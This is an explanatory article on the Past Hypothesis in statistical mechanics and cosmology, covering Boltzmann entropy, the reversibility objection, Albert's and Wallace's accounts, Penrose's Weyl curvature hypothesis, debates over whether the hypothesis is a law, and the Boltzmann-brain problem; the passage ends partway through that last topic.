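# The Past Hypothesis: why the universe began in low entropy

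## A half-melted ice cube: why reversible laws need a special beginning

The Past Hypothesis is the postulate that the universe began in one particular state of very low entropy. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of matter fit a given large-scale description. The philosopher David Albert named the postulate in *Time and Chance* (2000), but the idea goes back to Ludwig Boltzmann, a nineteenth-century Austrian physicist who helped found statistical mechanics, which explains heat by the motion of very many particles.

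The postulate answers an old puzzle. Ice melts in warm water, smoke disperses, people grow old, and nobody sees any of this run backwards. These are examples of the second law of thermodynamics, by which the entropy of an isolated system does not fall. Yet the laws that govern the particles work equally well in both directions of time. In Newton's mechanics, forces determine accelerations. Playing a film of moving particles backwards reverses every velocity but leaves every acceleration the same, so the reversed film also shows a motion that the laws allow. Modern particle physics has a small exception in the weak nuclear interaction. The philosopher of physics David Wallace (2012) explains in *The Arrow of Time in Physics* that this exception does not solve the puzzle, because the laws stay symmetric if one also exchanges matter with antimatter and left with right, and antimatter shows no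 sign of ageing backwards.

### Microstates, macrostates and entropy

A half-melted ice cube floats in a glass of warm water, and nothing enters or leaves the glass. The microstate of the glass is the exact state of every particle. Its macrostate describes large-scale properties, such as the amount of ice and the temperature of the water, and very many microstates share it. Phase space is the space of all possible microstates. In classical physics, each particle needs three numbers for its position and three for its momentum, so the phase space of N particles has 6N dimensions, and a single point in it represents the whole glass. A macrostate is a region of phase space, and the history of the glass is a curve that moves from region to region.

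To compare regions one needs a notion of volume. The standard choice is the uniform measure, also called the Liouville measure, which extends ordinary volume to the 6N positions and momenta. Boltzmann's entropy is

$$S = k \log W,$$

where W is the phase-space volume of the macrostate and k, Boltzmann's constant, is about $1.4 \times 10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin.

Because entropy depends on the logarithm of volume, a small difference in entropy can correspond to an enormous ratio of volumes. If each particle in a box of gas is equally likely to be in either half, independently of the others, the chance that all N are in the left half is $2^{-N}$. For 100 particles that is about $10^{-30}$. For a mole of gas, about $6 \times 10^{23}$ particles, it is about $10^{-1.8 \times 10^{23}}$, yet the corresponding difference in entropy, Nk log 2, is under six joules per kelvin. Similarly, when one gram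 of ice melts in a large bath of water at 20 °C, the total entropy rises by only about 0.08 joules per kelvin, but W grows by a factor of roughly $10^{2.6 \times 10^{21}}$.

### Why the ice will melt, and why it "was" more melted

Boltzmann's argument starts from the present macrostate, a half-melted cube in warm water, whose region we can call B. Nobody knows which microstate in B the glass occupies, so one weights them by the uniform measure: a part of B with a thousandth of its volume gets a probability of one in a thousand. This weighting is the Statistical Postulate. The regions with less ice are larger than B by factors like the one above, and the particles' motion is complicated, with nothing in it that would steer the glass towards small regions. Within minutes, nearly all the volume of B therefore flows into regions with less ice. The exceptions are microstates in which the molecules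 happen to move so that they give up their energy to the warm water and lock back onto the crystal. These take up a minute share of B and are scattered through it in tiny clusters, so the ice will almost certainly go on melting.

This has not been proved for real water. In *Can Conditioning on the "Past Hypothesis" Militate Against the Reversibility Objections?* (2004), the philosopher Eric Winsberg says that physicists have made its central step plausible without proving it or simply assuming it. Few people doubt it, though, and the problem lies elsewhere.

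However, the argument doesn't depend on the direction of time. Reversing every velocity in a microstate in B gives another microstate in B, because a lump of ice in water looks the same whichever way its molecules are moving. Reversal also leaves volumes unchanged, so the microstates in B that had more ice five minutes ago take up exactly as small a share as those that will have more ice five minutes from now. It follows that the ice was almost certainly *more* melted five minutes ago, has been growing out of warm water ever since, and happens to be starting to melt just now. This is the reversibility objection, and Josef Loschmidt put an early form of it to Boltzmann.

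One might suspect a slip. If whole cubes reliably turn into half-melted ones, how can nearly all half-melted cubes have come from somewhere else? A theorem of Liouville's gives the answer. Write H for the total energy. The laws of motion then take the form dx/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂x for each position x and its momentum p. The net outflow from any point of phase space is a sum of terms

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\frac{\partial H}{\partial p} - \frac{\partial}{\partial p}\frac{\partial H}{\partial x} = 0,$$

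so the points move like an incompressible fluid. A region can stretch into threads, but it keeps its volume. Let A be the region for a whole cube. Five minutes of motion carry nearly all of A into B, where it fills no more room than it did before, and B is vastly larger. Almost all of A goes to B, and almost none of B comes from A.

The Statistical Postulate therefore cannot hold at every moment. If it holds at noon, when the cube is whole, the cube will be partly melted at 12:05. If it also holds at 12:05, the cube was more melted at noon, which contradicts the assumption that it was whole then.

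The same problem applies to records of the past. A book about the Roman Empire is a highly ordered object, and if one applies the Statistical Postulate to the present alone, the book most probably came together by chance out of disorder. Albert gives the example of a photograph of himself at the age of five. On this reckoning, the picture was once yellower and more worn than it is now, it formed long ago from stray wisps of paper and emulsion, and there was probably never a boy who looked like that. More photographs, diaries or witnesses don't help, because they are all part of the present macrostate. The calculation already takes them into account, and it makes their agreement a coincidence. Even the evidence for mechanics is lost, because the experiments that support it survive only in records and memories. *Topics on Foundations of Physics* (2026) likewise concludes that the reasoning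 that correctly predicts equilibrium in the future also makes all memories and records of the past wrong, with high probability.

### Albert's remedy

The natural fix is to apply the Statistical Postulate to an earlier time. If we assume that the cube was whole five minutes ago and put the uniform measure over that macrostate instead, we get the right results for the last five minutes and for the future. But we also get the wrong result that the cube was probably half-melted ten minutes ago and then froze solid in warm water. If we move the assumption back to when the cube was in the freezer tray, we get the same kind of error for the time before that. Albert concludes that every such assumption gives wrong results for earlier times unless it is about the whole universe at its beginning.

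His finished package has three laws, which one applies together with whatever one knows of the world's present state:

1. The dynamical laws, for which Newton's law of motion stands in.
2. The Past Hypothesis: the world began in "whatever particular low-entropy highly condensed big-bang sort of macrocondition" cosmology will eventually arrive at.
3. The Statistical Postulate: the right probabilities for inferences about past and future come from the uniform measure over the microstates that fit everything else one has, laws and facts alike.

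Wallace (2023), in *The local quantum vacuum as the Past Hypothesis*, stresses that the Past Hypothesis is a placeholder for one specific macrostate, although many authors paraphrase it as the claim that the universe began in some low-entropy state. Because it refers to a specific macrostate, the hypothesis would still have content if entropy turned out to have no clear meaning for the universe's first moments. Identifying that macrostate is a question for cosmology.

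In symbols, let V(…) be the phase-space volume of the microstates that fit a list of conditions. The probability that the cube was whole five minutes ago is then

$$\frac{V(\text{whole then, half-melted now, Past Hypothesis})}{V(\text{half-melted now, Past Hypothesis})}.$$

Without the Past Hypothesis, this fraction is practically zero. The hypothesis rules out nearly all the microstates that would otherwise dominate, because they do not trace back to the required beginning. In the remaining microstates, a half-melted cube can have come about in two ways. Either someone took it from a freezer and entropy rose at every stage, or it froze by itself out of warm water, against odds of the size worked out above. The first is far more likely. Nobody has done this calculation for a realistic universe, and Albert says only that Boltzmann and the American physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs made the result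 plausible.

The Past Hypothesis restricts the glass to a tiny, atypical part of B, so we must also show that the ice should still be expected to melt. Albert answers that the microstates with a low-entropy past and those with a falling-entropy future are both scattered through B in tiny clusters, and that there is no reason for the two sets of clusters to overlap. We therefore learn nothing about whether a microstate has an abnormal future from knowing that it came from a special past. Much of what follows depends on this independence, which is also assumed because it is plausible.

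Boltzmann's reasoning has had successes with closed systems inside the universe, but *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time* (2025) lists as a separate assumption that it also works for the universe as a whole. If it does, the package yields far more than the second law, because a probability for every initial microstate, together with the dynamical laws, gives a probability for every possible history of the world. Albert and the philosopher Barry Loewer later called the package the Mentaculus, after a film character's "probability map of the universe".

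### Why there are records only of the past

People know much about the past that they could not work out from the present state of things and the laws of motion alone. Albert's example is a set of billiard balls on a frictionless table, where ball number 5 is now at rest. Calculating backwards to find out whether it hit another ball in the last ten seconds requires the present position and velocity of every ball. But anyone who knows that number 5 was moving ten seconds ago can conclude that it must have hit something. Inference from a record likewise uses the states at two times, now and some earlier moment, to work out what happened in between. Albert calls the earlier state the ready condition of the measuring device.

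A footprint shows that somebody walked on the beach only if the sand was smooth beforehand. A photograph may show that it was, but only if the photographic paper was blank when it went into the camera. The smooth sand and the blank paper are ready conditions, and checking each one requires an earlier one. The chain ends at a condition of which there can be no record, and Albert identifies it with the initial macrostate of the universe, the "mother" of all ready conditions. There is no matching assumption about the end of the universe, so there are no records of the future. Albert and Loewer add that, given the present and the Past Hypothesis, nearly all the probability falls on a few large-scale past histories, while it is spread over a great many future ones.

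*Present Records of the Past Hypothesis* is critical of Albert's account but defends it against the objection that people, and even bees, read records without any cosmology. Albert is explaining why such inferences succeed, and does not claim to describe how people or bees make them. A man who finds a half-melted block of ice in a warm room infers that there was more ice ten minutes ago because experience has taught him how ice behaves. Natural selection and experience have tuned him to regularities that, on Albert's view, hold because of how the universe began.

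The paper's own objection is harder to answer. It accepts that the probabilities concentrate on few past histories, but argues that we can make sense of this only by pointing to today's records, which are what Albert and Loewer set out to explain. It proposes starting instead from the "fork asymmetry", which is that correlated events tend to share a common cause in their past but not a corresponding common effect in their future. On this view the initial state is still fundamental, but the explanation depends on local patterns of cause and effect. The regress of ready conditions gives good reason to think that reading records requires some assumption about an earlier time, but it does less to show why a *low-entropy* beginning should be what makes footprints and photographs possible.

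### Does the universe's entropy settle what happens in a picnic cooler?

Winsberg accepts that the package explains why the entropy of the universe rises, but denies that it explains why an ice cube melts. Suppose somebody tips ice into lukewarm water in a picnic cooler and shuts the lid. The entropy of the universe will almost certainly rise over the next hour. But the cooler is a tiny part of the universe, and its entropy could easily fall while entropy elsewhere rises by slightly more.

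Winsberg argues that Albert needs a further principle to get from the universe to the systems within it: if the uniform measure holds over the universe's permitted microstates, it also holds over the microstates of every smaller system inside it. This principle gives the right forecast when the lid closes, but it fails half an hour later, when the ice is half melted. Before the lid closed, the water had been mixing with the rest of the world for billions of years, so the Past Hypothesis rules out none of its possible microstates. The principle then puts the plain uniform measure over all of them, which again implies that the ice was probably more melted a few minutes ago, so the principle is false. One could restrict it to the moment when the lid closes, but this looks like an older proposal that Albert rejects, in which a new statistical assumption is made each time a "branch system" separates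 from its surroundings. Albert had objected that there is no exact moment at which such a system begins, and no reason to pick the glass rather than the room or the building. Daniel Parker (2006), in *Thermodynamics, Reversibility and Jaynes' Approach to Statistical Mechanics*, likewise denies that a low-entropy beginning is necessary and sufficient for the asymmetry.

The best reply is that small systems normally inherit ordinary microstates from whatever produced them. In *The Nature of the Past Hypothesis*, a 2014 talk, Wallace gives the example of a glass of water on his desk. Earlier processes put the glass in its present state. It would be astonishing if they had left its molecules in one of the precisely arranged microstates that unmelt ice, unless somebody had arranged those processes, or their inputs, with the same care. Repeating the argument for earlier and earlier processes leads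 to the requirement that the universe's first microstate had no such arrangement.

This reply requires only that ice-growing microstates of the cooler be no more common among histories with the right beginning than among all the microstates that fit the present. It does not require Winsberg's false principle. This is the earlier independence assumption applied to a small system. Interactions produce delicate correlations all the time. For example, if one could exactly reverse every velocity in the half-melted cooler, the cube would grow back. The defender has to assume that such correlations are relevant to the cooler's past but make no difference to its future. That is very believable, but nobody has derived it from the laws. Winsberg has found a real gap in the derivation, though Albert's argument already had the same sort of gap at the level of the universe.

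### Which part of the hypothesis does the work

Wallace's reply concerns the fine structure of the first microstate rather than low entropy, which makes the postulate's name awkward. In *The Logic of the Past Hypothesis* (2011, published in 2023 in a volume on Albert's book), Wallace concludes that physics needs a hypothesis about the early universe, but that it is a mistake to read that hypothesis as a constraint on entropy.

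His reason comes from the way physicists derive irreversible equations, such as those for radioactive decay or heat flow. They start from the reversible laws, keep track of a few large-scale quantities, and discard the fine correlations among everything else. They let the system evolve for a short time, discard the correlations again, and so on. The correlations in a real system never vanish, yet this method gives the right equations, down to the numerical coefficients. Wallace argues that it works if the discarded correlations don't affect the later behaviour of the large-scale quantities. There are good technical reasons to expect this after any time at which the microstates follow a smooth distribution, such as the uniform one. Before that time, the same reasoning gives the equations in reverse. If the smooth distribution is placed at the beginning of the universe, there is no earlier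 time for the reversed equations to apply to. Wallace writes that the low-entropy part of the hypothesis "does no work whatsoever" in this derivation.

Two imaginary worlds begin in equilibrium, with the same macrostate and entropy, and differ only in their microstates. The first has an ordinary microstate, so it stays in equilibrium and every irreversible equation holds. The second has the microstate of a system that has just reached equilibrium, but with every particle's velocity reversed. It moves away from equilibrium, and the equations fail.

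The first world also contains no ice. The uniform measure at the beginning explains why any ice melts towards the future, but whether there is any ice to melt depends on the initial macrostate. Wallace treats this macrostate as a fact about the early universe that scientists infer in the usual way, by guessing an earlier state, working out what would follow and comparing the result with what they see. In both Albert's version and Wallace's, much of the explanation depends on a probability distribution over the first microstates of a universe that began only once. Harvey Brown (2017), in *Once and for all*, finds the role of objective probability obscure in both.

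Albert has conceded the main point. In the discussion after the 2014 talk, he agreed that to explain only the large-scale dynamics, "you need much less" than a particular initial macrostate. Wallace reports that in 2023 Albert was "happy to grant" that the asymmetry apparently requires only some form of the assumption about the measure. But Albert also wants one set of laws to underlie every inference that people make about other times, including the one from a puddle and a lump of ice to a freezer. A smooth distribution over *some* macrostate is not enough for that, because it matters which macrostate the universe actually began in.

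## The smooth early universe and Penrose's Weyl curvature hypothesis

Albert left it to cosmology to identify the universe's first macrostate, and the evidence at first seems to show high entropy. For roughly its first 380,000 years, the universe was a hot, opaque gas. When it had cooled to about 3,000 kelvin, electrons and nuclei combined into atoms and the gas became transparent. The light that escaped still reaches us as the cosmic microwave background. Its spectrum is almost exactly that of a body in thermal equilibrium, and its temperature varies across the sky by only about one part in 100,000. A gas that fills its container evenly at one temperature is the textbook case of maximum entropy, so it is hard to see how the universe's entropy could have risen from such a state.

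### Why a uniform gas can have low entropy

The answer is gravity, and Wallace shows how it works with a toy universe: an enormous number of identical particles in an enormous box. Two particles of mass m at a distance r have the potential energy

$$V(r) = -\frac{Gm^2}{r} + \lambda\left(e^{r_0/r} - 1\right).$$

The λ term makes particles repel each other strongly at distances below about $r_0$, like stiff balls. The G term is Newtonian gravity if G is positive and a long-range repulsion if G is negative. At the start, density and kinetic energy are the same throughout the box, and there is no overall motion.

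If the gravitational constant G were negative, gravity would be repulsive. Particles in a slightly denser region of a uniform gas would push each other apart, and the clump would dissolve. Squeezing the particles together would raise their potential energy and lower their kinetic energy, and phase-space volume falls steeply as kinetic energy falls. Clumpy macrostates would therefore occupy little phase-space volume, so the uniform gas would already be in equilibrium and almost nothing would happen for an extremely long time.

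With G positive, a slightly denser region pulls in more matter and becomes denser still. Clumping now releases potential energy and speeds the particles up, so they gain more phase-space volume in momentum than they lose in position. The particles' own motion works against this and smooths out small clumps before they can grow. The dividing line is the Jeans length, which is roughly

$$L_J \approx \frac{v}{\sqrt{G\rho}}$$

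for particles of typical speed v and density ρ. Clumps wider than this grow exponentially, however faint they are at first. (In a hot or dense enough box thermal motion would break them up again, so Wallace assumes a cold, thin gas.) The same uniform macrostate is thus the equilibrium of one toy universe and very far from equilibrium in the other.

The expansion of our universe changes how fast clumps grow but doesn't remove the basic instability. Faint variations in the early gas grew into galaxies and clusters of galaxies. These variations were much larger than random thermal motion would have produced, and some already spanned hundreds of thousands of light years. Wallace therefore argues that a Past Hypothesis about the moment of transparency would need a probability distribution over slightly uneven macrostates, rather than a simple statement that the gas was uniform. Cosmologists don't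 treat such a distribution as fundamental, and most trace the unevenness to inflation, a proposed phase of very rapid expansion much earlier.

### One part in 10^(10^123)

To find out how special the smooth beginning was, the British mathematical physicist Roger Penrose compared it with the most clumped state he could think of, a single black hole. Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking had shown in the 1970s that a black hole has an entropy proportional to the area of its horizon, the surface from which nothing returns. For a black hole of mass M that does not rotate,

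$$\frac{S}{k} = 4\pi\left(\frac{M}{m_{\text{Planck}}}\right)^2,$$

where the Planck mass is about $2.2 \times 10^{-8}$ kilograms. The observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ protons, with a mass of about $1.7 \times 10^{53}$ kilograms, or $8 \times 10^{60}$ Planck masses. In one black hole they would have an entropy of about $10^{123}$ in units of k. The background radiation, which dominated the entropy of the early gas, has only about $10^{88}$ in Penrose's estimate. Because entropy is the logarithm of phase-space volume, the smooth macrostate takes up a fraction

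$$\frac{e^{10^{88}}}{e^{10^{123}}} \approx 10^{-10^{123}}$$

of the space. At this level of precision it makes no difference that one has subtracted $10^{88}$, or replaced powers of e with powers of ten. This is the "1 in $10^{10^{123}}$" that Farr (2021), in *What's so special about initial conditions?*, cites as the main difficulty for the Past Hypothesis. Written out in full, the number would have far more zeros than the observable universe has particles.

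The calculation assumes that a horizon's area gives its entropy in Boltzmann's sense, as a measure of the number of microstates. Physicists have confirmed this by direct counting only for special kinds of black hole. The calculation also assumes a finite amount of matter. In an infinite universe, both volumes could be infinite and their ratio would be undefined. The exact mass matters less, since including dark matter would multiply the black hole's entropy by only about forty. The most questionable step is reading the fraction as a probability, which treats the universe's first microstate as if it had been picked at random from all of phase space.

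Entropy has risen a great deal since then. *A Larger Estimate of the Entropy of the Universe* (Egan and Lineweaver, 2010) puts the present total for the observable universe at about $3 \times 10^{104}$ k. Nearly all of it belongs to the supermassive black holes at the centres of galaxies. The one in the Milky Way, with some four million times the Sun's mass, has about $10^{90}$ k, more than all the background radiation in the observable universe. Black holes left by dead stars add about $10^{98}$ k, the background photons and neutrinos about $10^{89}$ k each, and ordinary stars only about $10^{81}$ k. These figures leave out the cosmic event horizon, the limit beyond which light will never reach us. If the horizon has entropy as a black hole does, it adds about $10^{122}$ k, more than everything else combined.

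But $10^{104}$, like $10^{88}$, is negligible next to $10^{123}$, so Penrose's formula gives today's universe, full of stars and black holes, the same "one part in $10^{10^{123}}$" as the big bang. The number measures how far the universe is from having all its matter in one black hole, and it would be almost the same if the universe had begun much less smooth.

### Ricci and Weyl curvature

Penrose also proposed a geometrical description of what was special about the beginning of the universe. Einstein's general relativity describes gravity as the curvature of spacetime, and it takes twenty numbers to specify the curvature at a point. Ten make up the Ricci curvature, which Einstein's equations determine from the matter and energy at that point, so it is zero in a vacuum. The other ten make up the Weyl curvature, which can exist where there is no matter.

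Ricci curvature from ordinary matter makes a small ball of freely falling dust start to shrink, while Weyl curvature stretches the ball in some directions and squeezes it in others, at first without changing its volume. The Moon raises tides on Earth in this way, and gravitational waves passing through empty space are pure Weyl curvature. A perfectly uniform expanding universe has no Weyl curvature, because it is the same in every direction. Tidal forces grow as matter collects into galaxies, stars and black holes. Inside a black hole, Weyl curvature increases without limit towards the singularity, where general relativity breaks down.

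In his 1979 essay *Singularities and Time-Asymmetry*, Penrose proposed that Weyl curvature vanishes, or at least stays very small, at the big bang, but not at final singularities such as those inside black holes. This is the Weyl curvature hypothesis. One common version, which Palessandro (2025), in *Time as a Cosmological Phenomenon*, uses, compares the two kinds of curvature:

$$P = \frac{C_{abcd}C^{abcd}}{R_{ab}R^{ab}} \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to 0.$$

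Here C is the Weyl tensor and R the Ricci tensor, and each product combines the squares of a tensor's components into one number.

Penrose expected a new law to underlie the hypothesis. If the universe recollapsed, its black holes would merge into a final singularity with enormous Weyl curvature. General relativity is symmetric in time, so it also allows the reverse, a big bang that starts out chaotic, with strong tidal forces. By the counting above, such beginnings vastly outnumber smooth ones. Penrose concluded that some law must forbid them, and that any law restricting the beginning but not the end cannot be symmetric in time. Because general relativity fails at singularities, he expected to find this asymmetry in a quantum theory of gravity. The small time asymmetry that physicists had already found in the weak interaction encouraged him.

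No accepted quantum theory of gravity exists yet. Chen (2020), in *The Past Hypothesis and the Nature of Physical Laws*, mentions first steps towards a quantum form of the Weyl curvature hypothesis in loop quantum cosmology, one of the candidate approaches. Penrose's reasoning also assumes that a law must enforce the smooth start, which other authors deny.

### Does Weyl curvature measure entropy?

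Small Weyl curvature at the start would help to explain the second law if growing Weyl curvature meant growing entropy. But Saridakis, Luciano and colleagues (2026) report in *Entropy applications in cosmology* that, after decades of work, there is no generally accepted definition of the gravitational field's entropy.

The ratio P is the simplest candidate. In standard models of an expanding universe filled with uneven dust, it grows as structure forms. The physicist William Bonnor found a counterexample in a ball of fluid that collapses while it conducts heat outwards and radiates it away. As the ball's scale a shrinks, its Weyl curvature grows like $a^{-2}$, but its density grows like $a^{-3}$ and its heat flow like $a^{-7/2}$. Ricci curvature therefore grows faster than Weyl curvature, and P falls although the process is plainly irreversible.

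Sussman, Nájera and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the gravitational "arrow of time"*, reply that Bonnor's result comes from how the ball joins the radiation outside it. The pressure at the ball's surface must equal the heat flow, and this condition determines how the collapse proceeds. They take the same family of solutions, remove the outside region and treat the model as an entire, almost uniform universe. They also reinterpret the heat flow as the motion of matter relative to the general expansion. P then grows from zero at the big bang, at first in proportion to $a^2$.

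This shows that Bonnor's result does not hold for the whole family, but it doesn't make P a measure of entropy. In the same models, P starts to fall once a cosmological constant, a fixed energy density of empty space, dominates the expansion. With roughly the proportions of matter and vacuum energy that astronomers measure today, their formula gives a peak when the universe was about half its present size, nearly eight billion years ago. Entropy has kept rising since then as stars burned and black holes grew. In models that have no cosmological constant and recollapse, P returns to zero as the final singularity approaches, where Penrose expected Weyl curvature to be large. The models assume perfect spherical symmetry and very small departures from uniformity, so they don't refute Penrose's hypothesis about real singularities, but they do count against using P to measure entropy.

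Timothy Clifton, George Ellis and Reza Tavakol proposed a more elaborate measure. They construct an effective energy density and pressure from the Weyl curvature, and then define the entropy through the ordinary thermodynamic relation

$$T\,dS = dU + p\,dV,$$

in which U is energy, p pressure and V volume. Their measure gives the right entropy for a static black hole, and it grows with structure in several models of uneven dust. Its weaknesses, according to Sarma, Nájera and Sussman (2026), in *Gravitational entropy in Petrov Type I spacetimes*, are that the construction has a unique result only for certain classes of spacetime, and that the "gravitational temperature" T does not follow from it. Clifton and his co-authors had to add a temperature by hand.

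In *What makes the gravito-thermodynamic arrow of time coincide*, Chakraborty and Goswami (2026) study spherically symmetric fluids without friction or heat flow. The entropy of the matter in these fluids stays constant, so any change must come from gravity. For physically reasonable fluids, they prove that gravitational entropy increases exactly when the shear scalar, which measures how the flow distorts a small volume of fluid, is negative. Negative shear tends to make neighbouring shells of matter run into each other, which they interpret as the start of structure. Without shear, gravitational entropy stays constant.

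The theorem makes the link between clumping and entropy more precise, but it does not yield an arrow of time. Running such a flow backwards gives another solution of Einstein's equations in which the shear has the opposite sign. So for every flow in which gravitational entropy rises, there is one in which it falls. As with the ice cube, something else has to explain why our universe contains the first kind.

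### Expansion, and Earman's objection

Smoothness is only part of what made the early universe special. The Sun produces most of its entropy by fusing hydrogen, and gravity's main role was to pull the gas together until fusion could start. *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time* stresses that there is hydrogen left to fuse only because the early universe expanded so fast. A few minutes after the big bang, nuclei were fusing everywhere. Had the expansion stopped then, these reactions would eventually have used up the hydrogen and left no fuel for stars. But the gas cooled and thinned out before they could, and most of the hydrogen survived.

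The Weyl curvature hypothesis does not explain the fast early expansion. Weyl curvature is unaffected by the universe's overall scale, so it is zero in any uniform universe, whether that universe expands quickly, slowly or not at all. Penrose's condition does apply at a big bang, and Einstein's equations link the expansion rate of a young, uniform universe to its density. The fast expansion therefore follows from the hot big bang, and the small Weyl curvature adds nothing to that explanation. A full statement of the Past Hypothesis needs both smoothness and fast expansion, so the philosopher Huw Price goes too far in calling smoothness the only anomaly needed to account for the low-entropy systems around us.

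In 2006 the American philosopher John Earman made a more radical criticism, calling the Past Hypothesis "not even false" because the entropy of the early universe is ill-defined. Boltzmann's formula requires a volume for each macrostate, and in general relativity it is unclear how to assign one. There are several ways to do it even for perfectly uniform universes, and the problem is harder for irregular universes because they have infinitely many degrees of freedom.

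Wallace replies that Albert's postulate is a placeholder for one specific macrostate, so it can hold even if that entropy is not well defined. On this reading, entropy is at most a guide to thinking in Albert's scheme. This answers the charge that the hypothesis has no content, but it doesn't justify Penrose's number, which is a ratio of the volumes that Earman questions. Albert also still needs a uniform measure within the initial macrostate.

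Wallace himself finds the word "macrostate" problematic. One way of dividing phase space into macrostates is better than another if it supports simple large-scale laws, but in Albert's scheme those laws already depend on the Past Hypothesis. The choice also matters physically, because in the toy universe the time that galaxies take to form depends on how even a "uniform" gas has to be. Wallace therefore suggests dropping the macrostate and stating a probability distribution directly. Each particle gets a random position, with every part of the box equally likely, and a momentum drawn from a bell curve. This rule uses neither entropy nor macrostates, and with enough particles it almost certainly produces a nearly uniform gas.

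### Does the first state need an explanation?

In 2004, Price and the American philosopher Craig Callender disagreed about whether the smoothness of the early universe needs an explanation. Price thinks it does and counts the smoothness among the great discoveries of physics, though he admits that nobody can explain it yet. Callender doubts that it needs an explanation, or that there could be one, because we usually explain a state by an earlier state and the laws, and nothing came before the first state. In his view, the smoothness may be a brute fact or a law.

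One common argument holds that the universe's first state can be left unexplained because it alone did not develop out of an earlier one. Farr calls this the "initialness defence". Price rejects it as a double standard. If astronomers discovered that all stars and galaxies would one day dissolve into a perfectly smooth gas, nobody would accept this as a brute fact about the end of the universe. The laws treat both directions of time alike, so in his view the beginning deserves no special treatment. Tim Maudlin, who believes that time has a built-in direction, can answer that the beginning produces what follows. Farr argues that even those who deny such a direction can keep a limited form of the defence, provided that certain causal conditions single out the initial state.

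Penrose's number supports Price's side less than its size suggests. It is a probability only if the first microstate was drawn at random from the whole of phase space, and nobody has evidence that it was. The success of the Past Hypothesis in explaining melting ice and reliable records is a reason to reject that assumption. But Price does not need the number. Matter was spread almost evenly over enormous distances, and it is reasonable to look for the cause of such a simple pattern, even if the search might fail.

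Chen argues that the Past Hypothesis is a law. His main argument starts from the second law of thermodynamics. We treat this as a genuine law, meaning that it is physically impossible, not just unusual, to build a machine that turns the heat of the sea into work and does nothing else. Chen holds that only more fundamental laws, together with mathematics, can explain a law. Since the Past Hypothesis helps explain the second law, he concludes that it must be a law too, and a fundamental one if nothing deeper explains it.

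The weak point is the premise that only laws explain laws. In the absence of air, all objects near the ground fall with an acceleration of about 9.8 metres per second squared. This regularity is reliable, and we can use it to work out what would happen to a stone if someone dropped it, yet it depends on the mass and radius of the Earth, which are not laws. Chen replies to such examples that the real law is conditional: given a body like the Earth, objects will very probably fall in this way. But one could also make the second law conditional, by saying that entropy rises given a suitable beginning, and leave that beginning as a mere fact.

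Chen's argument from records is stronger. As Albert had pointed out, without the Past Hypothesis the rest of the theory undermines the records of the experiments that support it. Chen concludes that the hypothesis must be one of the theory's basic principles, where it helps determine what is probable.

Whether such a basic principle counts as a law depends on what laws are. On the philosopher David Lewis's account, laws belong to the best summary of everything that happens, the one that best combines simplicity with information. The Past Hypothesis does well by this test because it is short and, when added to the dynamical laws, implies a vast number of further regularities. The exact first microstate would be more informative but would take far too long to state. Chen uses this contrast to separate the Past Hypothesis from all the other facts about how the universe began. Lewis thought that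 facts about the big bang might enter the best summary, but he reserved the word "law" for regularities. Chen adds that we can also think of laws as governing the world, as long as governing means limiting which histories are possible. A restriction on the first state limits them just as an equation of motion does.

The hypothesis refers to one particular time, which is unusual for a law. Chen compares it to Aristotle's physics, in which heavy things move towards the centre of the universe. If Aristotle had been right, a fundamental law would have mentioned a particular place. A vague boundary around the initial macrostate is more awkward, since we expect fundamental laws to be exact. Chen thinks quantum theory reduces this problem. In the version he calls the Wentaculus, the universe starts in a single quantum state that the initial macrostate determines, and there is no need for a separate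 probability distribution over initial quantum states.

If Chen is right, the chaotic beginnings that make up the rest of Penrose's phase space are physically impossible, and their number doesn't measure how lucky the universe was. Price could still ask why this law holds. Chen calls the Past Hypothesis only a candidate for a fundamental law, because a future theory might derive the smooth beginning from ordinary dynamics.

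## Boltzmann's random fluctuation and the Boltzmann-brain problem

Boltzmann made the first attempt to derive a low-entropy past from ordinary dynamics. In 1890 Henri Poincaré proved that a mechanical system confined to a finite region of phase space eventually returns arbitrarily close to its starting state. Ernst Zermelo used the theorem to argue against Boltzmann that entropy cannot rise for ever if the particles of the universe keep returning to old arrangements. Boltzmann gave more than one answer in 1896. One was that the universe started in a very improbable state, which is the Past Hypothesis in outline, and another did without a starting state.

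### A dip in an eternal equilibrium

In the Boltzmann–Schütz hypothesis, the universe is infinitely old, enormously large and, in Boltzmann's words, "in thermal equilibrium as a whole and therefore dead". Its particles never stop moving, so now and then a region the size of a galaxy drifts out of equilibrium by chance and later returns. Nothing can live in equilibrium, so any observers must be in one of these fluctuations. Boltzmann credited the idea to his "old assistant, Dr. Schuetz". Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, calls it arguably the first use in modern science of the anthropic principle, which takes into account that observers can only be where observers can exist.

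The hypothesis also gives an elegant account of the direction of time, which requires only time-symmetric laws and a great deal of time. Entropy falls on one side of a dip and rises on the other, and the same laws hold on both sides. Boltzmann compared past and future with down and up. Anywhere on Earth, "down" is towards the planet's centre, and "the past" would likewise be towards the bottom of the dip. Inhabitants of both sides would see entropy rise towards what they call the future. Gryb and Friederich (2025), in *An account of the arrow of time when scale is surplus*, add that about as many regions should have an arrow of time opposite to ours as have one like it.

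### Why small dips outnumber large ones

Over a very long period, a system in equilibrium should spend a share of its time in each macrostate that is proportional to the macrostate's phase-space volume. (This is an assumption about the dynamics, though a standard one.) Since W = e^(S/k), a dip that takes the entropy ΔS below its maximum has a probability of order

$$P \sim e^{-\Delta S/k}.$$

Depth is therefore exponentially expensive. A human brain contains roughly $10^{26}$ atoms. If arranging them costs about one k of entropy per atom, a brain that forms by chance out of a gas needs a dip of about $10^{26}k$. That is only an order-of-magnitude assumption, and in a cold, nearly empty universe, where the matter itself must first form out of radiation, Carroll gets about $10^{66}k$. The smooth early universe lay some $10^{123}k$ below the maximum, by Penrose's estimate. The ratio of the two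 probabilities is

$$\frac{e^{-10^{26}}}{e^{-10^{123}}} \approx 10^{10^{123}},$$

and putting $10^{66}$ in place of $10^{26}$ leaves it unchanged at this precision. A big bang produces many observers at once, but that hardly matters. Even on Carroll's most generous allowance, which includes people living in computer simulations, the observable universe holds about $10^{124}$ of them.

Nearly all observers in Boltzmann's universe would therefore be Boltzmann brains, which form by chance, with memories that record nothing real, and soon dissolve. Evolution can make a brain far more easily than chance can, given a planet with a hot star in a cold sky. In an equilibrium universe, however, that planet and star must first form by chance too, which requires a much larger, and therefore much rarer, fluctuation than forming a brain alone.

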